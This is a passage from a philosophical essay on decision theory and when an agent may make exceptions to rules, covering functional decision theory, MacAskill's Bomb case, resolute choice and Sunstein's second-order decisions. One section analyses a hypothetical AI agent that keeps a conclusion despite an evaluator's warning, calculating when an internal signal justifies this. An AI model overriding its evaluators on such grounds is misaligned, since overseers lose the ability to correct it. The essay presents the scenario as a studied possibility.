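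Solomon remains neutral about whether risk aversion is rational. If it is, causal theorists can adopt Buchak's theory, and if it isn't, they can dismiss the attraction of the envelope as a mistake. Neither response deals with the two buttons, though. Pressing with your right hand is worth exactly $5 more in both the worst case and the best, so it is also better by $5 for a risk-averse agent. If pressing with your left hand is rational, it must be for some other reason.

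### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory takes the likeness between a choice and its prediction into account when evaluating options. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, offer it as a solution to the counterexamples to both evidential and causal decision theory. An agent who follows it asks which output of her decision function, rather than which physical act, would have the best results. Her decision function is whatever turns her situation into a choice, and a good predictor may have worked out its output in advance. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) compares this to predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The person predicting and the calculator both depend on the addition function, though neither affects the other.

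In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor worked out your decision function, functional theory evaluates taking one box by supposing that the function's output is "one box" both now and when she made her prediction, which gives you the million. If Death used the same method to fill in his book, functional theory also values Damascus at −9 and Aleppo at −18. But functional theory ignores correlations that have nothing to do with the decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a predictor who relies on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. On the most natural reading, functional theory recommends taking both boxes in this case, and MacAskill finds it odd that the predictor's method should matter. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) accepts this recommendation as unproblematic.

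MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things follow the same procedure. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and vice versa. The calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign if the minus sign means the same there as it does here, but does just what ours does if the minus sign has the opposite meaning. The *Defense* replies that both calculators contain the same procedure for working out the sum, however people read the display. This is plausible for calculators, but a person and a predictor may share only some steps, and functional theorists need to say which steps have to match. Anyone who has to say when two situations are relevantly alike faces the same difficulty.

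### Bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise left it empty. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

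Under causal and evidential theory, you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, functional theory recommends Left, because if your decision function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. You would therefore take Left even though the bomb is there, knowingly burning to death to save $100. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy what he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, the condition that if you know exactly what each option will bring you, you should take the best one.

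You could reply here, as the saver did, that this situation is different because it contains your uniquely worst outcome. Whether that makes it relevantly different depends on what the predictor simulated. A comment on MacAskill's essay points out that the case doesn't specify whether the simulated you saw a bomb. If it saw an empty left box, you can adopt the policy "take Left if it is empty and Right if there is a bomb in it". The simulation then takes Left, so you will almost certainly find no bomb. If you find one, the predictor has made an error, which happens once in a trillion trillion predictions, and you can pay the $100 and live. Functional theory also recommends this policy, because what you would do on seeing a bomb had no effect on the prediction.

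*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rules out this escape by specifying that the predictor considered what you would do on seeing a bomb in the left box, so seeing the bomb doesn't distinguish your situation from the predicted one. If the predictor used a simulation that can't tell it is a simulation, you may not know whether you are the simulation or the real you, much as the absent-minded driver doesn't know which exit he has reached. Only the real you can burn, but you can't adopt a different policy for the simulation.

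A selfish agent could still choose Right in that position. She could reason that if she is a simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, Left will kill her. She would be disregarding the effect of a simulation's choice on the real person, who will find a bomb if the simulation takes Right. An agent who also cares about the real person might take Left. If the predictor made the prediction without simulating anyone, the agent can be sure that she is real.

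The *Defense* replies to MacAskill that people who would take Left almost never see the bomb. It quotes a comment comparing his objection to calling airline passengers morons because their plane crashed, when flying was reasonable given what they knew. Demski similarly replies that functional theorists should judge a policy by its expected utility before the agent learns anything, using the probabilities that define the problem.

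MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then learns that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy from the start is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. A policy can respond to new information, and in most cases it should. Bomb is different because your response to seeing the bomb affects how likely you are to see it.

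So if the choice is judged in advance, it depends on how bad it would be to burn to death. A person who would take Left even on seeing a bomb has a one in a trillion trillion chance of dying, while a person who would take Right will almost certainly pay $100. The first policy is better if burning to death is less bad than losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If the predictor were wrong 1 per cent of the time, the first policy would be better only if burning to death were less bad than losing about $10,000. Most people value their lives at far more than that, so functional theory would recommend that they pay the $100. Its shocking advice in MacAskill's case comes from the combination of a terrible outcome and an almost perfect predictor.

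The comparison with airline passengers leaves out what MacAskill finds unacceptable in Bomb, which is that you would take Left knowing about the bomb. The passengers boarded without knowing that their plane would crash. One commenter on the *Defense* replies that nothing in the problem guarantees that the scene described is real, since your policy helps determine whether it ever happens. Another commenter answers that if something is happening to you, it is real.

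Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, agrees with the second commenter. He says he is sure that he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. In his main example, a blackmailer will reveal a ruinous secret unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant once someone is blackmailing you, since you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He thinks that how you came to face a choice is generally no reason to choose one way or the other.

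Schwarz doubts that agents who follow functional theory always do better, even over a lifetime. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not exist. So the theory tells him to have children, although he already exists and could be happier without them.

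He also objects that functional theorists must suppose something mathematically impossible, that a function gives an output it doesn't give, and that they haven't explained how to do this. One of his worries about relevant similarity is that if you imagine your decision function giving a different answer in this problem, and can't hold its answers to other problems fixed, the theory may recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in some other kind of problem. A saver might then have to refuse her operation because of what the same function would output in a problem about doodads.

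Schwarz prefers to judge theories by how well they do across many decision problems, however the agents came to face them. By that standard, anyone who sees the bomb does better by paying the $100. Defenders of functional theory prefer to count how often each kind of agent sees a bomb, and Schwarz admits that he can't prove to them that his standard is better.

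## When may an agent treat a case as an exception?

The saver who pays for an operation she would die without is also following a policy of saving except when she risks the worst outcome. An objector who judges choices by policies can judge this policy too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she will need one such operation in her life. It costs her 10, and dying without it is a loss of 1,000. She will also see twenty doodads that seem special to her. Each is worth 1 to her, but buying them all would use up her savings, a further loss of 50.

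| Policy | Result over her lifetime |
|---|---|
| Never spend the savings | −1,000 |
| Spend only to avoid death | −10 |
| Spend whenever something seems special | −10 + 20 − 50 = −40 |

The policy-based argument therefore supports an exception for death and opposes one for whatever seems special.

An exception seems sound only if the agent can recognise the exceptional feature when she chooses, the feature goes with a real difference in results, and she endorsed the exception before the temptation arose. The absent-minded driver would do well to make an exception at the second exit, but he can't tell when he has reached it. Someone who comes across the best cookies in the state can recognise them, but they will affect her weight just as other cookies do.

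The endorsement condition can rule out an exception even when the other two conditions hold. Suppose a cigarette does a smoker more good after a bad day at work than after a good one, and he can easily tell the two apart. He might still not have agreed in advance to smoke after bad days, because he has three bad days a week and knows that a day looks worse when he wants a cigarette.

Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so the endorsement often has to be hypothetical. White's rule about hypothetical plans allows for this, since it doesn't apply if something relevant has changed in a way the agent couldn't have foreseen. But people giving in to temptation often say "I would have agreed to this." The claim is more convincing if the agent has evidence that she can tell real exceptions from false ones.

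### A signal that distinguishes the cases

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, discusses an example that lets us say exactly how good that evidence must be. An AI agent examines a software library and correctly infers that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record finds no particular error but warns, misleadingly in this case, that investigations like this one usually turn out to be defective. The part of the agent that assesses its own reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion. The agent is epistemically akratic, meaning that it believes something while also believing that its present evidence doesn't justify that belief.

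Agolli sets out what he calls the "policy defense" of building an agent so that it always abandons conclusions its self-assessment rejects. An agent that can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones can either keep every conclusion its self-assessment rejects or give them all up. If the warnings are usually right, giving them all up does better. The agent can't justify keeping a conclusion by claiming that this warning is an exception, because it could say the same about every warning.

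The defence works only if the agent can't tell accurate warnings from misleading ones well enough to do better than it would by always deferring, a premise Agolli calls No Discrimination. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that people normally can't make this distinction perfectly, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect. Agolli replies that an artificial agent could have an internal signal of sound reasoning that affects which conclusions it keeps but that it can't use when assessing itself.

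His example has 1,000 conclusions that have drawn a warning. Of these, 900 are ill-founded (the reasoning behind them was defective) and 100 are well-founded. Keeping a well-founded conclusion scores 1, keeping an ill-founded one scores −1, and giving up a conclusion scores 0. An agent that gives up everything scores 0, and one that keeps everything scores 100 − 900 = −800. Suppose that the signal is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 well-founded and 45 ill-founded conclusions, and scores 50. No Discrimination is false for this agent, so the policy defence fails.

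More generally, let π be the proportion of warned conclusions that are well-founded, *v* the value of keeping a well-founded one, and *w* the cost of keeping an ill-founded one. Following the signal is better than giving up everything if the signal is more than

(1 − π)*w* / (π*v*)

times as likely in well-founded cases as in ill-founded ones. To see why, let *s* and *t* be the probabilities of the signal in the two kinds of case. Following the signal gains π*sv* − (1 − π)*tw* per warned conclusion on average, which is positive when *s*/*t* is above the threshold. In the example, π is 0.1 and *v* equals *w*, so the threshold is 9. The signal is 19 times as likely in well-founded cases, which is more than enough.

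Weaker signals give different results:

| Signal present in well-founded cases | Signal present in ill-founded cases | Ratio | Score from following the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 95 − 45 = 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 80 − 180 = −100 |

Even the weakest of these signals is informative, since about 31 per cent of the conclusions the agent keeps by following it are well-founded, compared with 10 per cent of all the warned conclusions. But if a signal's ratio is below 9, the agent does better to ignore it and give up all the warned conclusions. So an exception can be based on a real difference and still not be worth making, because genuine exceptions are too rare and the agent mistakes too many ordinary cases for them.

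The shopper's feeling that "this one is different" is a signal of the same kind. To test how reliable it is, she could write down each time she has the feeling and check a month later whether the purchase was worth making. She would also have to record the purchases that didn't give her the feeling, because it can't help her identify exceptions if she has it about every purchase.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion does ten times as much harm as keeping a well-founded one does good, the threshold rises to 90, and even Agolli's signal isn't good enough. But for the saver, failing to make a justified exception is much worse than making an unjustified one. Suppose 1 in 100 alarms about her health is real, and that she gains 1,000 units by responding to a real alarm and loses 10 by responding to a false one. The threshold is then 99 × 10/1,000 = 0.99.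 A sign that is equally common in real and false alarms has a ratio of 1, which is above the threshold, so she should respond to every alarm, although nearly all of them will be false.

### Who checks the signal?

An agent that trusts its original reasoning might argue that because its conclusion is true, the warning must be misleading. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the agent uses the disputed conclusion to defend the method that produced it. Similarly, the shopper can't show that her feeling is reliable by pointing out how special the doodad is. Agolli says that relying on the signal doesn't have to involve bootstrapping, as long as someone has shown that the signal is reliable by comparing the conclusions the agent keeps with the facts.

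Showing that the objector is usually right is also not enough, because it may still be wrong in most of the cases where following it would change the agent's decision. Agolli gives the agent's self-assessment some evidence of its own, such as a favourable result from a fallible check of the reasoning. The self-assessment is then correct about 920 of the 1,000 warned conclusions. But it implies that the agent should give up 101 of the conclusions that the signal leads the agent to keep, and 57 of these are well-founded. Giving up all 101 would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

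An objection that is too weak to rule out an exception can still be a good reason for the agent to check a conclusion before reporting it. Suppose each check subtracts 0.2 from the agent's score and always reveals whether the reasoning was sound. Reporting the 101 disputed conclusions unchecked scores 57 − 44 = 13. Checking them all and reporting only the well-founded ones scores 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking isn't worthwhile for the 39 kept conclusions that pass the self-assessment, because only one of them is ill-founded.

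Agolli presents all this as a possibility and does not claim that any current system fits the example. In some studies, researchers could detect a language model's errors better from its internal states than by asking the model. But those studies measured whether the answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that a model has a signal of sound reasoning that its self-assessment can't use but that still guides what it keeps after a credible warning.

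### Resolute choice

Endorsing an exception beforehand matters only if the earlier judgment has some authority over the later choice. Suppose a woman takes a thriller to bed. She would most like to read one chapter, would rather read nothing than stay up until three, and knows that after the first chapter she will want to keep reading. A naive chooser ignores this prediction, opens the book and reads until three. A sophisticated chooser plans around it and leaves the book closed. A resolute chooser decides to read one chapter, reads it and turns off the light.

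Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser treats her earlier plan as relevant to what she should do now, instead of looking only at what can still happen. Suppose she planned to go to bed before finishing a murder mystery. She can still stay up if a neighbour's house catches fire, because her plan wasn't meant to cover that. But wanting to know who the murderer is gives her no new reason to stay up, since she expected to want this when she made the plan.

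Resolute choice sometimes seems to be an ability to commit oneself, and sometimes a view about which considerations should count. If the woman lacks the ability, "read one chapter" is bad advice, even if the plan is good. If she has it, she may still ask why she should use it once she would rather keep reading.

### The Binding Principle

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a case in which lacking such an ability is disastrous. Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, a loss of 10. She believes that accepting one piece has no bearing on whether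 she accepts the others. One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so accepting each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts every piece and ends with 1 − 10 = −9.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, don't blame decision theory for this result. If Eve could bind herself, she would commit to accepting some finite number of pieces and stay in Eden. Their defence assumes what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, which says that a theory's counterintuitive results don't count against it if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

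Meacham rejects the principle because an Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. He likens appealing to this ability to defending causal theory in Death in Damascus by saying that the man would do better if he had a coin whose result Death couldn't predict, even though he doesn't have one. If no theory could help Eve without giving her the ability to bind herself, that would be a good excuse for failing to help her, but some theories can.

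Meacham calls his own example committal decision theory. It tells agents to do what they would have bound themselves to do if they had been able to. Let a strategy *S* specify an act for every decision problem, where a problem includes what the agent believes at that point. The value of *S* is

Σ *c*(*w* : *S*) *u*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all the ways *w* that the world might be, *u*(*w*) is the agent's initial utility for *w*, and *c*(*w* : *S*) is her initial probability for *w* if she follows *S*. The agent should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present problem. The strategy can take account of everything she has learned, although she uses her initial beliefs to evaluate it. Unlike McClennen's theory, Meacham says, this one doesn't require her to have actually committed herself earlier.

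A strategy of accepting the first 100 pieces gives Eve nearly the whole apple and keeps her in Eden. Accepting 101 would be slightly better, and 102 better still, so no number is best and she has to settle for one that is good enough. When Satan offers her piece 101, accepting that one extra piece would do no harm. But the same is true of every later piece, so this doesn't justify an exception. An exception to a sound rule needs a real difference between the cases, even if the rule's cut-off is arbitrary.

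Meacham also describes a man who keeps making exceptions because of new evidence. He is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, and Death has predicted where he will go. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns back. Then the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. Night falls in five hours, and if he is still in the desert then, jackals will kill him, which would be a worse death. He dithers for four hours, then walks to the nearer city to avoid the jackals. His evidence does change each time, but he could have foreseen that it would change whichever way he went.

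He would avoid this under committal theory, but Meacham admits that the theory has odd results of its own. It implies that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar should go there and not drink, because that is her best plan, even if she thinks she will probably drink.

### Plans that one shouldn't carry out

Under causal decision theory, even a perfectly rational agent may be unable to carry out a plan that it was rational to choose. Schwarz adapts a case of Ahmed's to show this in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*. You can take a closed box alone, take it together with an empty open box, or toss a coin to decide between the two. The closed box contains $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that you would take it alone. She can foresee that you will toss the coin, but not how it will land. Before you see what is in the closed box, you must bet on whether she correctly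 predicted how many boxes you took. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet she was right | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
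| Coin, bet she was wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Suppose you have to choose a whole plan. If you settle on taking one box and betting that she was right, you will be sure she predicted one box, so taking both boxes and betting that she was wrong will look better. The other plans without the coin have similar problems. Only tossing the coin and betting that she was wrong still looks best once you have chosen it. Each prediction is then equally likely, so the plan is worth $75.

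If you make the two choices separately, you can take one box, be sure she foresaw it, and bet that she was right, for $125. The version of causal theory that Schwarz discusses recommends this, because it tells you to pick the best of the options that still look best once you have chosen them. So you shouldn't carry out the only plan you could rationally choose, and you shouldn't bind yourself at the start, even if you can.

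In another of his examples, an agent departs from her plan halfway through. She can press or not press each of two buttons, and an infallible predictor has set the payoffs. At the start, pressing both is the only plan that still looks best once she has chosen it, and it pays $10. After pressing the first, she has learned only that she did what she planned. But not pressing the second now also passes this test and pays $12, so by the same theory she should stop there.

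Schwarz explains that in the coin case, people who can choose a whole plan do worse because the predictor has given them worse options. He argues that, except in some cases he calls bizarre, a rational plan is irrational to carry out on this version of causal theory only if having control over the whole sequence is bad news of this kind. The saver's ability to plan doesn't lead anyone to give her worse options. But his argument also assumes that the agent's basic desires don't change and that she receives no relevant information along the way. The woman with the thriller can't use his result to show that putting the book down would be rational, because her basic desires may change.

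### Don't Make Things Worse

One reply to arguments that appeal to plans is the principle "Don't Make Things Worse", which some philosophers defend in the debate about MacAskill's Bomb case. On this principle, it isn't rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. If the saver knows that she will die without the operation, she therefore may not refuse it for the sake of her rule. The principle resembles MacAskill's own principle of Guaranteed Payoffs.

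Critics object that always following the principle can make things worse. A causal theorist who expects reliable predictors to examine her in future would want to become someone who sometimes breaks the principle, because the predictors would then treat her better. She would still want to follow it in cases where the prediction was made before she changed. Critics find dividing cases by the date of the prediction awkward and think she might as well judge every choice as part of a policy.

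Defenders answer that a standard for judging acts needn't also be the best procedure for making decisions. Many utilitarians, for instance, think that an act is right if it produces the most happiness, but that people who try to calculate this every time produce less. Such a theory implies that people shouldn't use it to make decisions, but that doesn't refute it. Pettigrew would disagree, since he claims that no theory that forbids its own use can be correct. It may also be that no theory can both avoid making things worse and be worth adopting, though both demands are attractive.

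The principle is a poor test for exceptions because it treats a certain loss of one dollar like a certain loss of one's life. It also implies that the woman who is certain to eat a doughnut at all her other visits should eat one today, and it will imply the same at her next visit.

### Threats and vague exceptions

An exception for the worst outcome can also encourage other people to threaten it. If a criminal learns that the saver will spend her savings only to avoid death, he knows to threaten to kill her. Her willingness to pay for medical treatment, by contrast, doesn't make illness more likely.

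Suppose she loses 10 each time she gives in to a threat and 1,000 if a threat is carried out. If people know that she gives in, she receives 50 threats and loses 500. If they know that she refuses, few will threaten her, but there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will do so anyway and carry out the threat, so her expected loss is 100. Refusing is the better policy unless that chance is 50 per cent or more. Her earlier reason for responding to every alarm depended on her responses not affecting the number of alarms.

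She can therefore endorse an exception for illness but not for extortion, even if she faces the same death in both cases. Once someone has threatened her, refusing to pay may no longer be best according to causal decision theory, unless it discourages later threats. If she can't tell a real danger from one staged to get her money, she has to choose a single policy for both, as the absent-minded driver does for his two exits.

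A vague exception creates a similar problem even when there is no opponent. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) discusses series of choices that are each reasonable but harmful in total. He suggests that a person might allow herself fudge brownies only on holidays. Or she might presume against them but allow herself one on special occasions, when celebration is in the air and "the brownies look particularly amazing". Brownies tend to look amazing to anyone who wants one, so that last condition does little to limit the exception.

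Even a small error rate can make the rule fail. Suppose the woman at the doughnut shop allows herself a doughnut on special occasions, and 8 of her 100 visits fall on real ones. If she wrongly counts 5 per cent of the other 92 visits as special, she can expect to eat 4.6 more doughnuts and will probably go over ten. She would do better to write the eight dates in her diary in advance, although she would then miss out on unexpected occasions, such as a friend's engagement.

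### When firm rules are worth their crudeness

Rules that allow no exceptions also lead to mistakes. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) give the examples of a speed limit that applies to a careful driver rushing a friend to hospital, and a ban on dogs in restaurants that keeps out a police dog looking for a bomb. They say that rational people try to minimise the sum of the burdens of making decisions and the harms of getting them wrong. If people could make perfect decisions without any burden, they would usually do best to judge each case individually.

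Making decisions takes time and can cause anxiety and boredom. According to Sunstein, firm rules suit people who face many similar decisions and need to plan ahead. They can also help people who don't trust themselves to resist temptation. He warns that these burdens can't be measured on a single scale, so any calculation that adds them up is only an illustration.

Suppose that never touching her savings spares the saver 1 unit of agonising on each of 500 occasions, but once prevents her from paying for a life-saving operation, a loss of 1,000 units. The rule leaves her 500 units worse off than if she had judged every case correctly. If she adds an exception for threats to her life, and checking for them takes 0.1 units of effort on each occasion, she is 450 units better off than if she had judged every case correctly. A firm rule is worth following despite its mistakes when they are small,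 and an exception for a very bad outcome is worth adding when she can check for it reliably and with little effort.

The saver may not know whether an exception applies. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption, under which someone acts in a certain way until she learns of a good reason not to. If the saver's rule is "save, except when my life is in danger", and she has found a lump but doesn't know what it is, she can't work out from the rule whether to spend. If she presumes in favour of saving, she can keep saving while she waits for the test results. But she needs to get the tests, because a presumption is dangerous if she avoids finding out whether it still holds.

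She can also let someone else decide. Sunstein notes that people who find self-control particularly hard may do better to delegate a decision than to make a rule about it. A doctor who gains nothing from the operation can judge whether she needs it, and has no reason to exaggerate the danger to justify spending her money.

An agent sometimes has reason to refuse exceptions because misjudging one could lead to the worst outcome. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention a former smoker who might adopt a ban on even a single cigarette late at night. The ban will occasionally deprive him of a pleasant cigarette that would have done no harm, but a misjudged exception could start him smoking again, which may be the outcome he fears most.
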